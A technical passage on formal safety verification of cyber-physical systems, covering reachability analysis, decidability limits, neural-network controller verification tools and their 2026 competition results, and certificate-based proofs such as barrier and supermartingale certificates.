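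*Inner-approximate Reachability Computation via Zonotopic Boundary Analysis* (2024) describes how to compute an inner approximation, a set that contains only reachable states. If this set overlaps the unsafe set, the model is certainly unsafe, which falsifies the property without a search for an individual counterexample. There is no such overlap for the turning square, so the verdict stays "unknown" until somebody uses a better enclosure.

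One option is to cut the starting square into smaller squares and follow each one separately. Sixteen pieces are enough to verify one full turn, since no box then extends beyond 4.75. Two full turns take 4,096 pieces. In a system with ten variables, cutting each variable's range into four parts already gives about a million pieces.

### A game against the worst disturbance

While a flowpipe tests one given controller, Hamilton-Jacobi reachability computes what the best possible controller could achieve against the worst possible disturbance. It treats the controller and the disturbance as opponents in a game, as Cleaveland and colleagues also did for aircraft encounters.

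Let l(x) be a safety margin that is positive outside the unsafe set and zero or negative inside it. For the braking car, l can be the gap to the obstacle. The controller acts to maximize the smallest margin along the trajectory, and the disturbance acts to minimize it. The value function V(x, t) is the smallest margin that results when both act optimally from state x at time t until time T. *Estimation-Aware Reachability* (2026) explains that if V is positive, the controller can keep the system out of the unsafe set until T whatever the disturbance does. If V is zero or negative, the disturbance can force the system into the unsafe set.

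Suppose the car travels at 20 m/s and can brake at 8 m/s², but a disturbance can push it forwards at up to 1 m/s². The worst disturbance pushes at full strength until the car stops, which leaves 7 m/s² of braking and a stopping distance of 20²/14 = 28.57 m. If the game lasts long enough for the car to stop, V is 1.43 m for an initial gap of 30 m and −0.57 m for an initial gap of 28 m, so no controller can guarantee safety from the 28 m gap.

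For most systems nobody can read off the best play like this, so the computer finds V by working backwards from T, where V equals l. At each earlier moment, V is either the present margin or the result of playing on, whichever is smaller. In symbols,

$$
\min\Big\{\, \frac{\partial V}{\partial t} + \max_u \min_d \; \nabla V \cdot f(x,u,d),\;\; l(x) - V \Big\} = 0 ,
$$

where ∇V lists the rates at which V changes with each state variable. The order of "max" and "min" means that the disturbance may react to the controller's present command, though not to its future ones. This gives the disturbance a slight advantage and makes the result conservative. The maximising command also tells an engineer how to control the system.

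The same method can include a goal. *Contingency-Aware Planning via Certified Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (2026) defines the set of states from which a controller can reach a target before a deadline without entering the unsafe set on the way, despite any disturbance.

The standard methods store V on a grid, which quickly becomes intractable as the number of state variables rises (*A Classification-based Approach for Approximate Reachability*, 2018). With 100 grid values per variable, two variables need 10,000 points and three need a million. Six need 10¹² points, or 8 terabytes at eight bytes per point. A quadcopter has twelve variables for its position, velocity, orientation and rotation, which would need 10²⁴ points. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (2017) reviews ways to reduce this exponential growth.

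*Fast Reachable Set Approximations via State Decoupling Disturbances* (Chen, Herbert and Tomlin, 2016) treats some state variables as disturbances to split the problem into smaller ones. With 100 grid points per variable, splitting a four-variable problem into two two-variable problems would reduce the grid from 100 million points to 20,000. The result remains sound because the disturbance can vary in every way the real variable can. But it can also jump in ways the real variable cannot, so the method may reject safe states.

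### What no algorithm can decide

Better enclosures and faster computers reduce the number of "unknown" verdicts, but no program can eliminate them for all hybrid systems. In *What's Decidable about Hybrid Automata?*, Henzinger, Kopke and colleagues (1998) located the boundary between decidable and undecidable cases quite precisely. They studied rectangular automata, hybrid systems in which each mode allows each variable to change at any rate within a fixed interval. In their example, the water level in a tank falls by 2 to 4 cm per second with a valve in one position and rises by 1 to 3 cm per second with the valve in the other.

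Whether such a system can reach a given state is decidable if the system never compares variables that change at different rates and resets a variable whenever that variable's range of rates changes. Henzinger and colleagues' algorithm for this case translates a system with n variables into one with 2n + 1 clocks that all run at the same speed, for which reachability was already known to be decidable. Dropping either restriction makes the problem undecidable. Even a system of ordinary clocks becomes undecidable with the addition of a single stopwatch, a clock that the system can pause and restart.

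The proof makes a hybrid system imitate a computer program. Two counters that a program can increase, decrease and test for zero are enough for any computation. A hybrid system can store a count of n as a clock reading of 1/2ⁿ, so that adding one to the count halves the reading. The system is built to reach a certain state if and only if the program stops. An algorithm that decided reachability would therefore also decide whether any given program stops, and Turing proved that no algorithm can do that.

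This construction needs impossibly accurate clocks, because it represents a count of 100 as a reading of about 8 × 10⁻³¹, which the slightest disturbance would destroy. This suggests asking a question that allows for small errors.

Gao, Avigad and Clarke (2012), in *δ-Decidability over the Reals*, proved that an algorithm exists for such questions. It takes logical sentences about real numbers in which every variable has a bounded range. The sentences may contain sines, exponentials and the solutions of most ordinary differential equations. For any such sentence and any positive δ, the algorithm establishes either that the sentence is true or that a slightly stronger version is false. For instance, the stronger version of "some x in this range is greater than 0" is "some x in this range is greater than δ". If the largest x in the range is δ/2, both answers are correct and the algorithm may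 return either. The problem becomes undecidable again if one drops either the bounded ranges or δ.

*δ-Complete Analysis for Bounded Reachability of Hybrid Systems* (Gao, Kong and colleagues, 2014) applied this to hybrid systems with a limit on time and on the number of mode switches. The algorithm returns "safe" if it has proved that the exact model cannot reach an unsafe state within those limits, and "δ-unsafe" if the model could reach one after loosening every condition in its description by δ. For example, a car that stops one millimetre from a wall may count as δ-unsafe when δ is one centimetre. Gao and colleagues argue that engineers should still treat such a system as unsafe, because small disturbances are unavoidable in the physical world.

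That seems right for most machines, but δ loosens the model's formulas, and this loosening applies again at every switch, so a trajectory may end up much further than δ from the original one. A "safe" answer also does not prove that the loosened model is safe, since both answers may be correct for the same model.

The theorem does not guarantee speed either, because the worst-case running time is exponential. Gao and colleagues' tool, dReach, solved a problem about a quadcopter with three mode switches in 14 seconds and one about a prostate cancer treatment in about six minutes. But it did not finish in a reasonable time on a system with only three variables and simple polynomial equations, because the software it uses to enclose the solutions of differential equations failed. Another tool, Flow*, enclosed the same system's solutions tightly and efficiently.

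### Systems designed to be verified

In *Reachability analysis*, Mitra concludes from the undecidability theorem that automatic verification of safety properties is impossible for rectangular automata. No algorithm can do this for every rectangular automaton, but particular ones can still be proved safe. For example, a thermostat breaks the reset rule because the room keeps its temperature when the heater switches on. But if the heater switches on at 18 degrees and off at 22, and the room warms only while the heater is on, it is easy to check that the temperature stays between 18 and 22.

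An engineer who wants a proof can choose a system in a decidable class, design the controller around an invariant, as in the braking example, or leave a safety margin. The δ-decidability theorem shows why a margin helps. If a system would remain safe even after its description is loosened by δ, then "δ-unsafe" would be a wrong answer, so the algorithm must eventually return "safe" for the chosen time limit. Undecidability therefore does not prevent a proof over a limited time for such systems, although the computation may still take too long.

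Someone who builds a machine for performance and looks for a proof afterwards has no such assurance. Adding even one stopwatch can take a model out of the decidable class.

### Results from the 2026 competition

Geretti and colleagues report on the 2026 ARCH-COMP competition, in the category for nonlinear systems without neural networks. Six tools attempted seven problems, and the organisers did not rank the tools. Holzinger and Ladner (2026), in *ARCH-COMP'26 Repeatability Evaluation Report*, judged the results of five of the tools repeatable.

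In one problem, a car has to follow a planned path without hitting obstacles or leaving the road. The model has ten variables, five for the car and five for the planned path. It assumes that the sensors measure the car's position to within 2 mm, which is very optimistic for a real road. Three tools verified the model's safety, in 32 to 573 seconds. JuliaReach was the fastest, but its result is weaker than the other two because it treated each disturbance as an unknown constant, whereas the problem allows disturbances to vary over time.

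The enclosures varied widely in tightness. For a seven-variable model of enzyme activity with its largest set of starting states, JuliaReach took 0.9 seconds and enclosed the final value of one concentration in a range of width 0.031. DynIbex cut the starting set into 64 pieces, took half an hour, and got a range of width 2.07. Since both ranges contain all the true values, the second is at least 60 times wider than necessary. PRoTECT, a tool that searches for barrier certificates, proved the same model safe for unlimited time in 4.4 seconds.

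A pair of coupled oscillators was harder to analyze. Ariadne could not finish because it would have had to split the starting set too many times. The CORA team split the set into 13 pieces and added artificial switching boundaries to shrink the enclosure, which would otherwise have "explode[d] in size". JuliaReach needed only 0.4 seconds.

On a model of a chemical reaction, the tools had to enclose the sum of three concentrations to within 10⁻⁵. The tools that compute flowpipes took between 25 seconds and almost two hours, depending on the tool and the reaction rates. The theorem prover KeYmaera X took 0.2 seconds to prove that the sum never changes, whatever the reaction rates. Adding the three equations shows this, because whatever one substance loses, another gains.

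The largest problem was an electrical grid with 15 differential equations and 27 algebraic ones, and only CORA solved it, in about five minutes. Tools can analyze much larger models when the dynamics are linear. Althoff (2026), in *ARCH-COMP26 Linear Dynamics*, describes a vibrating-beam benchmark with 200 to 2,000 state variables.

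## Neural network controllers inside the loop

When a neural network replaces the hand-written controller, a reachability tool has to enclose the network's commands as well as the plant's motion. Methods for doing this build on those for analysing a network on its own.

### Bounding a network on its own

A typical question for open-loop verification is whether a braking network commands a deceleration of at least 4 m/s² for every distance between 20 and 30 metres and every speed between 15 and 20 m/s.

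The simplest way to bound a network's output is to pass ranges through the network unit by unit. Take a network whose input x lies between −1 and 1 and whose output is ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). Each unit's output lies between 0 and 1, so the method concludes that the sum lies between 0 and 2. But the two units are never both positive, so the sum equals the absolute value of x, which lies between 0 and 1. The method's bound is too loose because it ignores that both units depend on the same x.

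Splitting the input range at 0 fixes this. For x between 0 and 1, the second unit is off and the output is x. For x between −1 and 0, the first unit is off and the output is −x. The output ranges from 0 to 1 on each half, and therefore on the whole input range.

A solver can also treat every unit exactly. Suppose a unit receives a number z between L and U, where L is negative and U positive, and outputs y. Add a variable a that must be either 0 or 1, and require

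$$
y \ge 0, \qquad y \ge z, \qquad y \le U a, \qquad y \le z - L(1-a).
$$

If a = 1, these inequalities force y = z, and if a = 0, they force y = 0, so they describe the ReLU exactly. A solver for mixed-integer linear programs, in which some variables must be whole numbers, can search for an input that breaks the property. If no such input exists, the property holds. But the solver may have to try both values of a for every unit that could be on or off.

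In *Reluplex* (2017), Guy Katz, Clark Barrett and colleagues proved that this problem is NP-complete for ReLU networks. A counterexample is easy to check once found, but an algorithm that always decided quickly whether one exists would also solve thousands of other problems for which nobody knows a fast method. The problem is hard because ReLU units can imitate logic. If a, b and c are each 0 (false) or 1 (true), then 1 − ReLU(1 − a − b − c) is 1 when at least one of them is true and 0 when none is. More units can penalise inputs strictly between 0 and 1. Finding the largest possible output of such a network then determines whether a long list of "this or that or that" conditions can all hold at once, which is a standard NP-complete problem.

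NP-completeness concerns the worst case. Over a small range of inputs, most units in a trained network may be always on or always off, and only the others make verification hard.

### CROWN and branch and bound

Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2018) introduced a faster but less exact method, CROWN, in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions*. It bounds each unit by two straight lines instead of two numbers. For z between −1 and 1, ReLU(z) lies below the line (z + 1)/2 and above any line αz with α between 0 and 1. In the example above, the upper lines for the two units are (x + 1)/2 and (−x + 1)/2. Their sum is exactly 1 because x cancels. CROWN finds the true range without splitting because the lines for both units are written in terms of the same x.

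In a larger network, the method substitutes such lines layer by layer until it has a bound on the output in terms of the original inputs. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, write the result as

$$
F(x) \ge a^{\top} x + b \qquad \text{for every } x \text{ in the box.}
$$

The right-hand side is smallest when each input with a positive coefficient in a is at its lower limit and each input with a negative coefficient is at its upper limit. If this smallest value is above zero, F is positive throughout the box. The same procedure works for sines, products and other operations, as long as each one has linear bounds.

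Any slope α between 0 and 1 gives a sound bound, so a program can tune the slopes to make the final bound as tight as possible. But even with the best slopes, straight lines are sometimes too crude. For example, ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − ½) has a maximum of ½ for x between −1 and 1. Ranges give an upper bound of 1, and the best straight lines give ¾, so neither method can prove that the output stays below 0.6.

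Splitting at 0 helps here too. In the left half, both units are off and the output is 0. In the right half, the first unit outputs x and the second outputs at least x − ½, so the difference is at most ½. The second unit may still be on or off in this half, but the lower bound x − ½ is now enough to establish that limit.

Branch and bound automates this. The program computes bounds for the whole box and stops if they prove the property. Otherwise it looks for a counterexample, and if it finds none, it splits the problem in two and repeats. It can split the range of an input, or it can split on a unit, treating the unit as on in one case and off in the other. The tool α,β-CROWN combines the two methods, and Li and colleagues report that it can process tens of thousands of boxes at once on a graphics processor. The program needs few splits to prove a property that holds by a wide margin, but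 it may need impractically many if the property barely holds.

### The ACAS Xu networks

The main test of Reluplex was ACAS Xu, the version of ACAS X for unmanned aircraft, which advises turns instead of climbs and descents. Like ACAS X, it used a large table of scores. To fit the policy into a small computer's memory, researchers trained 45 networks to imitate an early prototype of the table, one for each combination of the previous advisory and a time until loss of vertical separation. Each network has 300 ReLU units and five inputs, which describe the intruder's position and heading and the speeds of both aircraft. It scores five advisories: "clear of conflict", and weak or strong turns to the left or right.

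Katz and colleagues wrote ten properties that such networks ought to have. One is that the network must not advise "clear of conflict" if an intruder is close, directly ahead and flying towards the aircraft. Their solver builds on a method for linear inequalities and at first lets values violate the ReLU equations. It then repairs the equations one at a time, and splits a unit into its two cases only when repeated repairs of its equation fail. With this solver, the team proved most of the ten properties for the networks tested. The solver also found counterexamples to some properties and ran out of time on others.

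These were among the first proofs about networks designed for a realistic task, but none shows that aircraft following the advice avoid each other. A network could alternate between "weak left" and "weak right" every second as an intruder approaches. It would satisfy the property above because it never advises "clear of conflict", but the turns would cancel out and the aircraft would fly more or less straight at the intruder. Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer make the same point about open-loop analysis in general in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*.

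In *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, Bak and Tran (2022) modelled the two aircraft together with the networks. They divided the possible encounters into small cells and rounded the network's inputs to one representative point per cell, so running the network once gave the advice for the whole cell. Working backwards, they looked for the cells from which an aircraft following this advice could enter a near mid-air collision, then the cells that lead to those, and so on.

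When this search did not prove safety, Bak and Tran shrank the cells until they found trajectories on which the original networks, without any rounding, also led to near mid-air collisions. Sensor noise or a slow response cannot explain these failures, because the analysis assumed perfect sensors, immediate and ideal turns, and an intruder that only flies straight. The result shows that a network can satisfy many sensible open-loop properties and still fail to prevent near mid-air collisions. The networks imitate an early prototype, so the result doesn't show that a fielded version of ACAS Xu is unsafe.

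### Joining the network to the plant

Most closed-loop tools alternate between analyzing the network and analyzing the plant. The controller reads the state at fixed intervals and holds its command until the next reading. For each interval, the tool bounds the network's output over the set of possible states, then computes a flowpipe for the plant under all commands within those bounds. The set at the end of the flowpipe becomes the network's input set for the next interval.

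This is sound, but the result can be too loose to be useful if the tool passes only ranges from one part to the other. Suppose a cart is x metres from its target. Every half second, a network reads x and sets the cart's speed to u = ReLU(−x) − ReLU(x) metres per second, which equals −x. The cart's next distance is x + u/2 = x/2, so each step halves it.

If x starts between −1 and 1, the network's output also lies between −1 and 1. A tool that tracks only these two ranges has to allow for a cart at 1 metre that moves away from its target at 1 m/s, so it encloses the next position between −1.5 and 1.5. The enclosure grows by half at every step. After ten steps it extends to almost 58 metres, while the real cart is within a millimetre of its target.

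Linear bounds avoid this because they express the command in terms of the state. The first unit is at most (1 − x)/2 and the second is at least x, so

$$
u \le \tfrac12 - \tfrac32 x, \qquad\text{and therefore}\qquad x + \tfrac{u}{2} \le \tfrac{x}{4} + \tfrac14 \le \tfrac12 .
$$

The lower bound works the same way, and the enclosure shrinks by half at every step, exactly as the true range does.

Tools preserve this dependence in different ways. CORA represents both the network's output and the plant's state as polynomial zonotopes. CROWN-Reach uses CROWN to compute linear bounds on the network and inserts them into Taylor models of the plant. Tools also have to preserve the dependence from one control step to the next. *Closing the Loop* (Akinwande et al.) distinguishes a concrete analysis, which encloses the states in a new box after every step, from a symbolic one, which bounds later states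 in terms of the starting state. The symbolic analysis is tighter, but its formulas grow with the number of steps. It also needs the boxes from a concrete analysis first, because the linear bounds on each unit depend on the range of that unit's input.

### What the tools could prove in 2026

The same annual competition that compared tools on nonlinear systems has a category for network controllers. *Artificial Intelligence and Neural Network Control Systems* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) reports on 12 benchmarks and four tools, all run on the same hardware. Some benchmarks have several versions, so CORA, one of the tools, attempted 23 problems. It verified 14 (one for a reduced starting set), falsified seven and returned "unknown" for two.

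To falsify a property, CORA first simulates random runs. If one breaks the property, it encloses that run with reachability analysis, since a simulation may contain numerical errors.

The table shows six of the problems.

| System | State variables | Network's hidden units | Horizon | Starting set | Verdict and time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | 6 | 5 layers of 20 | 5 s | Car ahead at 90–110 m, own car at 10–11 m, each speed within a 0.2 m/s range | Verified: immrax 0.1 s, JuliaReach 0.5 s, CROWN-Reach 2.9 s, CORA 3.2 s |
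| Quadrotor | 12 | 3 layers of 64 | 5 s | Positions and velocities between −0.4 and 0.4, no tilt or rotation | Verified: CORA 33 s, CROWN-Reach 3,466 s. Unknown: JuliaReach 9.5 s |
| CartPole | 4 | Not given | 10 s | Cart position and pole angle within 0.1 of zero, their rates within 0.05 | Verified for a smaller starting set: CORA 227 s. Unknown: CROWN-Reach 6.5 s |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 2 layers of 256 | 40 s | Both coordinates 70–106 m, both velocities between −0.28 and 0.28 m/s | Unknown: CORA 95 s, JuliaReach 7.5 s |
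| Navigation, standard training | 4 | 2 layers of 64 | 6 s | Both coordinates 2.9–3.1, at rest | Verified: CROWN-Reach 135 s, CORA 412 s |
| Navigation, robust training | 4 | 2 layers of 64 | 6 s | As above | Verified: CORA 2.3 s, JuliaReach 7.6 s, CROWN-Reach 22 s, immrax 33 s |

A tool missing from a row has no verdict for that problem. The immrax times are not strictly comparable to the others, because immrax models the network as updating its command continuously.

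In the cruise-control problem, the car ahead suddenly brakes, and the network has to keep a gap of at least 10 metres plus the distance its own car covers in 1.4 seconds. All four tools proved this easily. The quadrotor has to rise to a target altitude and stay there. CROWN-Reach proved this only after cutting the starting set into 1,024 pieces, which is why it took almost an hour. JuliaReach succeeded only for starting positions and velocities within 0.004 of zero, one hundredth of the full range in each of six dimensions.

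CartPole is a pole balanced on a moving cart. The proof has to show that after 8 seconds the pole stays almost exactly upright in the middle of the track. CORA proved this after shrinking each side of the starting set to 40% of its length, which in four dimensions leaves 0.4⁴, or less than 3%, of the original volume. CROWN-Reach's result is listed under "Balancing", which seems to be the same problem. The controller acts every 0.02 seconds, so a 10-second analysis passes through the network 500 times, and any looseness can build up with each pass. Sasaki and colleagues suggest this is one reason most tools struggled.

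The docking problem remains unsolved, although the model of the spacecraft's motion is linear. CORA's enclosure grew uncontrollably over the 40 seconds. Sasaki and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the safety property, a speed limit that depends nonlinearly on the distance to the other spacecraft. The starting set also leaves little margin. At the corner nearest the other spacecraft, the limit is 0.403 m/s and the highest starting speed is 0.396 m/s, so an enclosure that overestimates the speed there by 0.008 m/s includes unsafe states. JuliaReach proved the property when the starting velocities were limited to 0.14 m/s in each direction, which leaves a much larger margin.

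The two navigation controllers show how much training can affect verification. They are the same size and have the same task, driving a robot around an obstacle to a goal. The standard controller learned from individual states, while the robust one was trained on a whole set of nearby states at each update, to limit how much small differences in the state would change the output. CORA's proof was about 180 times faster for the robust controller. CROWN-Reach needed 640 pieces for the standard controller but 25 for the robust one, and JuliaReach could verify only the robust one. Engineers who want a proof therefore have reason to consider the verification tool when they choose a training method.

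A robust controller can still be unsafe. In the double-pendulum benchmark, three tools showed that the controller labelled "more robust" violates its safety property. CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach showed this using a run from one corner of the starting set. The "less robust" controller was checked against a different, looser property. CROWN-Reach verified it in 67 seconds and JuliaReach in 14 minutes, while CORA returned "unknown".

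The organisers used the same 12 benchmarks in 2025, and the verdicts hardly changed. The clearest progress was in speed. For example, JuliaReach had needed 40 minutes for that double-pendulum proof a year earlier.

### Working from both ends

Enclosures loosen with every forward step, so one remedy is to take fewer forward steps. *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Katz and colleagues, 2026) works forwards from the starting states for most of the time horizon and backwards from the end for the rest.

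One way to prove that a system avoids an unsafe set is to over-approximate the states from which it could enter that set during the last few steps. If the forward enclosure of reachable states never meets the unsafe set before those steps begin, and misses this backward set when they begin, the system is safe for the whole period.

Proving that the system reaches a goal requires a set of states from which it is certain to get there, whatever the disturbance. This set must be an inner approximation, because an over-approximation might include states that miss the goal, which would make the proof unsound. If the forward enclosure fits entirely inside this set, the system reaches its goal.

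Going backwards through a network is difficult because very different inputs can produce the same output. FABRIC starts with a box around the whole region in which the system operates. It encodes the network exactly, as above, encloses the plant's equations between piecewise linear bounds, and uses a mixed-integer solver to find the smallest and largest value of each state variable among the states that may lead to the target. These values define a smaller box. The bounds are tighter over this box, so repeating the calculation can shrink it further. In a six-variable model of an aircraft's orientation, this produced a backward set more than 2,900 times smaller than an earlier method did.

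For the inner approximation, the program samples points in that box and keeps those that certainly reach the target. It fits a new box inside the region they span, then runs a forward analysis to check that every state in the new box reaches the target. A box containing a state that misses the target fails this check, so sampling doesn't make the method unsound.

The benefit depends on the problem. On a 50-step model of a simple car, with a network twice the size of the competition's, forward analysis took 2,928 seconds. FABRIC, with 47 forward steps and three backward ones, took 385 seconds to prove that the car reaches its goal and 409 seconds to prove that it avoids the unsafe states. Akinwande and colleagues point out that one forward analysis checks both properties, so its time should be compared with FABRIC's total of 793 seconds, which is still 3.7 times faster. For the two smaller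 networks on this model, FABRIC is about 2.2 times faster by the same comparison.

On an easy 20-step problem, FABRIC was slower than forward analysis alone because its backward analysis took more time than it saved. On the aircraft model, which ran for only ten steps, FABRIC proved the avoidance property about 1.7 times faster but took longer to prove the goal property. Proving both properties took about twice as long as with forward analysis alone.

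### Branch and bound on the whole loop

FABRIC encodes the network exactly, which limits it to ReLU units and takes a lot of computation when the network is large. CLIPPER, the algorithm in *Closing the Loop*, instead applies the open-loop method of linear bounds and splitting to the entire closed loop.

Tools such as CROWN need linear bounds on every operation, but the plant may contain a complicated function of several variables. CLIPPER starts from upper and lower bounds on this function at the points of a grid. It chooses a slope for a linear lower bound, then moves that bound down until it lies below the lower bounds at every grid point, and does the reverse for the upper bound. The resulting bounds are sound for any slope, so the program can tune the slopes as it does for ReLU units. The verifier can then treat the plant as another layer of the network, and 50 control steps as one long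 computation.

CLIPPER can split the starting set, a network unit, or the range of a state variable at a later time. The last option has no counterpart in open-loop verification. In two tests that allowed 96 pieces, splitting at later times as well as at the start gave final sets 1.4 and 1.7 times smaller than splitting only at the start.

Akinwande and colleagues tested CLIPPER on 12 problems from the 2025 competition and count ten as solved. In four of the 12, the property does not hold, and "solved" means only that the program computed a reachable set. CLIPPER proved six of the eight properties that do hold. CORA solved eight problems, and three of the other four tools solved four each. CLIPPER took half a second on cruise control, compared with 60 seconds for CORA, but it was slower than CORA on the simple car (79 seconds against 13) and on both navigation problems. CLIPPER reports states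 as axis-aligned boxes, which overestimate the reachable set when the motion rotates it (the wrapping effect).

These results are for a simplified plant. The researchers replaced each differential equation with steps in which the rate of change stays constant, so that all the tools could run on the same model. They found that three properties the 2026 competition tools had proved in continuous time fail in the stepwise model, so the simplification can change whether a property holds. In the stepwise tests, no tool could verify the quadrotor, although CORA and CROWN-Reach had verified it in the competition.

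On these benchmarks, CLIPPER never split a network unit. The simple car's controller has 500 units, but only seven could be either on or off in the first analysis. Most of the looseness came from the plant's equations, so for controllers of this size the network is often not the main difficulty.

The balance may be different when the controller reads images. In a separate test, CLIPPER analysed a model of emergency braking in which one network generates a camera image from the distance to an obstacle and another chooses the braking force. *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems Using Composition and Unrolling* (Cai, Fan and Bak, 2025) had divided the distances and speeds into 10,000 cells. After 374 hours of computation on graphics processors, 3,868 cells were neither proven safe nor falsified. The CLIPPER analysis settled 1,116 of these and left 2,752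 open. For 1,105 of the settled cells, it only had to show that drag alone would stop the car in time, even if the network never braked.

### From benchmarks to a long drive

Sasaki and colleagues call the networks in their benchmarks "fairly simple", and none has more than a thousand units or five hidden layers. The docking controller, with two layers of 256 units, has about 68,000 weights and constants. The largest emergency-braking networks mentioned earlier have up to 60 million parameters, nearly 900 times as many. Open-loop tools can handle some larger networks, but a closed-loop analysis has to pass through the network again at every control step.

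The starting sets are narrow too. The cruise-control proof covers speeds of 30 to 30.2 m/s for the controlled car and 32 to 32.2 m/s for the car ahead, with neither car accelerating at first. Covering both speeds from 0 to 40 m/s in slices of that width would take 40,000 runs. At about 3 seconds per run, CORA would need a day and a half. If both accelerations also varied, and each range needed 20 slices, there would be 16 million runs, which would take about 1.6 years on the same computer. Many computers could share this work, so it is feasible for a small controller. But each further variable multiplies the number of runs again, and some of the starting states would be unsafe whatever the network did.

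Time is the harder limit. A proof that covers five seconds can be useful for a manoeuvre with a definite end, such as braking hard or changing lanes, but a drive lasts much longer. Teuber and colleagues argue that guarantees measured in seconds are often insufficient for deployment, and that the safety of cruise control must not depend on the length of the trip.

Repeating the five-second proof would prove safety for longer only if every run ended back in the starting set, as with the heated room. The competition's cruise-control problem doesn't require this, and there is no reason to expect it, because the range of starting speeds is narrow and the car ahead has already begun to slow down.

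## Proofs without a time limit for learned controllers

A proof that covers a whole drive needs an invariant that holds whatever commands the neural network controller gives. Researchers have two main ways to get one. They can train a second network as the certificate and check it, or they can take a set of rules already proved safe and show that the controller always obeys them.

### Training a certificate and checking it

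Mandal, Amir and colleagues (2024), in *Formally Verifying Deep Reinforcement Learning Controllers with Lyapunov Barrier Certificates*, use a function V that proves both that a system avoids unsafe states and that it reaches a goal. Their systems move in steps. If x⁺ is the state that follows x under the network's command, V has to satisfy

$$
\begin{aligned}
V(x) &\le \beta && \text{for every starting state } x,\\
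V(x) &\ge \alpha && \text{for every unsafe state } x,\\
V(x) - V(x^{+}) &\ge \varepsilon && \text{for every } x \text{ outside the goal with } V(x) \le \beta,
\end{aligned}
$$

where α is greater than β, and ε is positive. V starts at β or below and falls at every step, so the system cannot enter an unsafe state on its way. V also can't keep falling forever within a bounded region, so the system must reach the goal. The conditions don't restrict what happens after that, which suits a task that ends on arrival.

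The cart from the previous section halves its distance x from the target at every step. Suppose it starts within 1 metre, the goal is to get within 0.1 metres, and 2 metres or more is unsafe. Then V = |x| is a certificate with β = 1, α = 2 and ε = 0.05, because V falls by |x|/2 at each step. This certificate proves that the cart gets within 0.1 metres in at most 18 steps, although the cart needs at most four.

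For harder systems, Mandal and colleagues train V and the controller together on sampled states to reduce a penalty, which is positive if a sampled state violates a condition or only barely satisfies it. When the penalty reaches zero, they run Marabou, a sound verifier for neural networks, to search all the relevant states for a violation. If Marabou finds one, they add points near it to the training data and train again. They stop when Marabou proves that no violation exists. This loop is an example of counterexample-guided inductive synthesis.

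A penalty of zero proves nothing about the states between the samples. Suppose the samples for the cart are the multiples of 0.02 metres, and training produces V = |x| with a narrow spike between 0.31 and 0.32 that reaches 0.8 at 0.315. Three extra ReLU units are enough to create this spike. The penalty depends only on V at the samples and at the states that follow them. These are all multiples of 0.01, so the spike does not affect the penalty. But a cart at 0.63 metres moves to 0.315, and V rises from 0.63 to 0.8.

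The final check would find this violation. The proof depends only on that check, so if V passes, the proof holds regardless of how the training went.

### Certificates for a docking spacecraft

Mandal and colleagues tested the method on a model of a 12 kg spacecraft that has to dock with another. The model has four state variables and the same speed limit as the competition's docking problem. Ordinary training easily produced controllers that docked, but many of them broke the speed limit. One with two layers of 32 units docked in all 4,000 simulated runs but obeyed the limit in only 5% of them.

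For the proofs, the researchers used a controller with two layers of 20 units and a certificate with two layers of 30. They wanted the smallest networks for which the loop would finish in a reasonable time. They ran the loop five times for each of five starting regions, with a limit of 12 hours per run. Only one of the 25 runs succeeded, for the smallest region, which extends 1 metre from the target in each direction.

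They then fixed V in advance at a low value in the goal and a high value in the unsafe set, so training only had to learn its values elsewhere. With this change, all five runs succeeded for the 2-metre region, taking two hours on average. The method also worked for 3 metres, but not for 4 or 5.

To prove docking from farther away, Mandal and colleagues combined several certificates. The first controller docks from a small region, and its certificate proves that every state with V ≤ β leads safely to the goal. A second controller, which starts farther out, only has to reach one of those states. A third can aim for the states that the second certificate covers, and so on. A simple program switches from one controller to the next. With five stages, the researchers took a little over nine hours to prove docking from anywhere in the 11-metre region. This region has about 13 times the area of the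 3-metre one but is still much closer to the target than the competition's starting set, which begins at 70 metres.

The proof covers only the moments when the controller acts, because the model advances in discrete time steps. Certificates for continuous motion are harder to check. Teuber and colleagues noted in 2024 that researchers had verified such certificates for learned controllers only when the network had a single linear layer.

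### Checking certificates with α,β-CROWN

In their 2026 tutorial, Li and colleagues check a certificate by combining the controller π, the plant's update rule f and the certificate V into one function,

$$
F(x) = V(x) - V\big(f(x, \pi(x))\big).
$$

The verifier α,β-CROWN then uses branch and bound to try to prove that F is positive throughout a box. Li and colleagues argue that this scales better than sum-of-squares programming and most other earlier methods of checking certificates, because it can use graphics processors. Their introductory example has only two state variables, each between −2 and 2, so it does not test how well the method scales.

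In that example, V is zero at the equilibrium both before and after the step, so F is zero there and the verifier can't prove that it is positive. The example therefore adds a small tolerance, requiring V after the step to be less than 0.9V + 10⁻⁶. Applying this inequality repeatedly gives an upper bound on V that approaches 10⁻⁵ rather than zero, so it proves that the system gets very close to the equilibrium but not that it converges to it.

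The check also covers only states inside the box. To use it for a proof without a time limit, an engineer has to choose a level c such that every state with V ≤ c lies in the box, and the system has to start in one of those states.

### Certificates for random disturbances

Some disturbances have no useful bound. For example, a wind model may allow gusts of any strength, with stronger gusts being less likely. No controller can keep a car on the road in all such gusts, but it may still be possible to prove that the car is unlikely to leave the road.

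Abate uses the term "neural proof" for a trained and checked certificate together with the rule that it has to satisfy. For random systems, many of these rules use supermartingales. A supermartingale is a function of the state whose expected value after the next step is no higher than its present value. If V is a supermartingale that is never negative and is at least α in every unsafe state, then

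$$
\Pr(\text{the system ever reaches an unsafe state}) \;\le\; \frac{V(x_0)}{\alpha},
$$

where x₀ is the starting state. V behaves like a gambler's money in a game that is fair or worse. A gambler who starts with 1 dollar and can't go into debt has at most a 1% chance of ever reaching 100 dollars. If the chance were higher, the expected winnings would exceed 1 dollar. So if V starts at 1 and is at least 100 in every unsafe state, the system has at most a 1% chance of ever becoming unsafe.

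A different rule proves that the system reaches its goal with probability one, for example by showing that the expected value of V falls by at least a fixed amount at every step outside the goal. Even this is slightly weaker than a proof about every trajectory. For example, a fair coin tossed repeatedly will eventually land tails with probability one, but an endless sequence of heads is logically possible.

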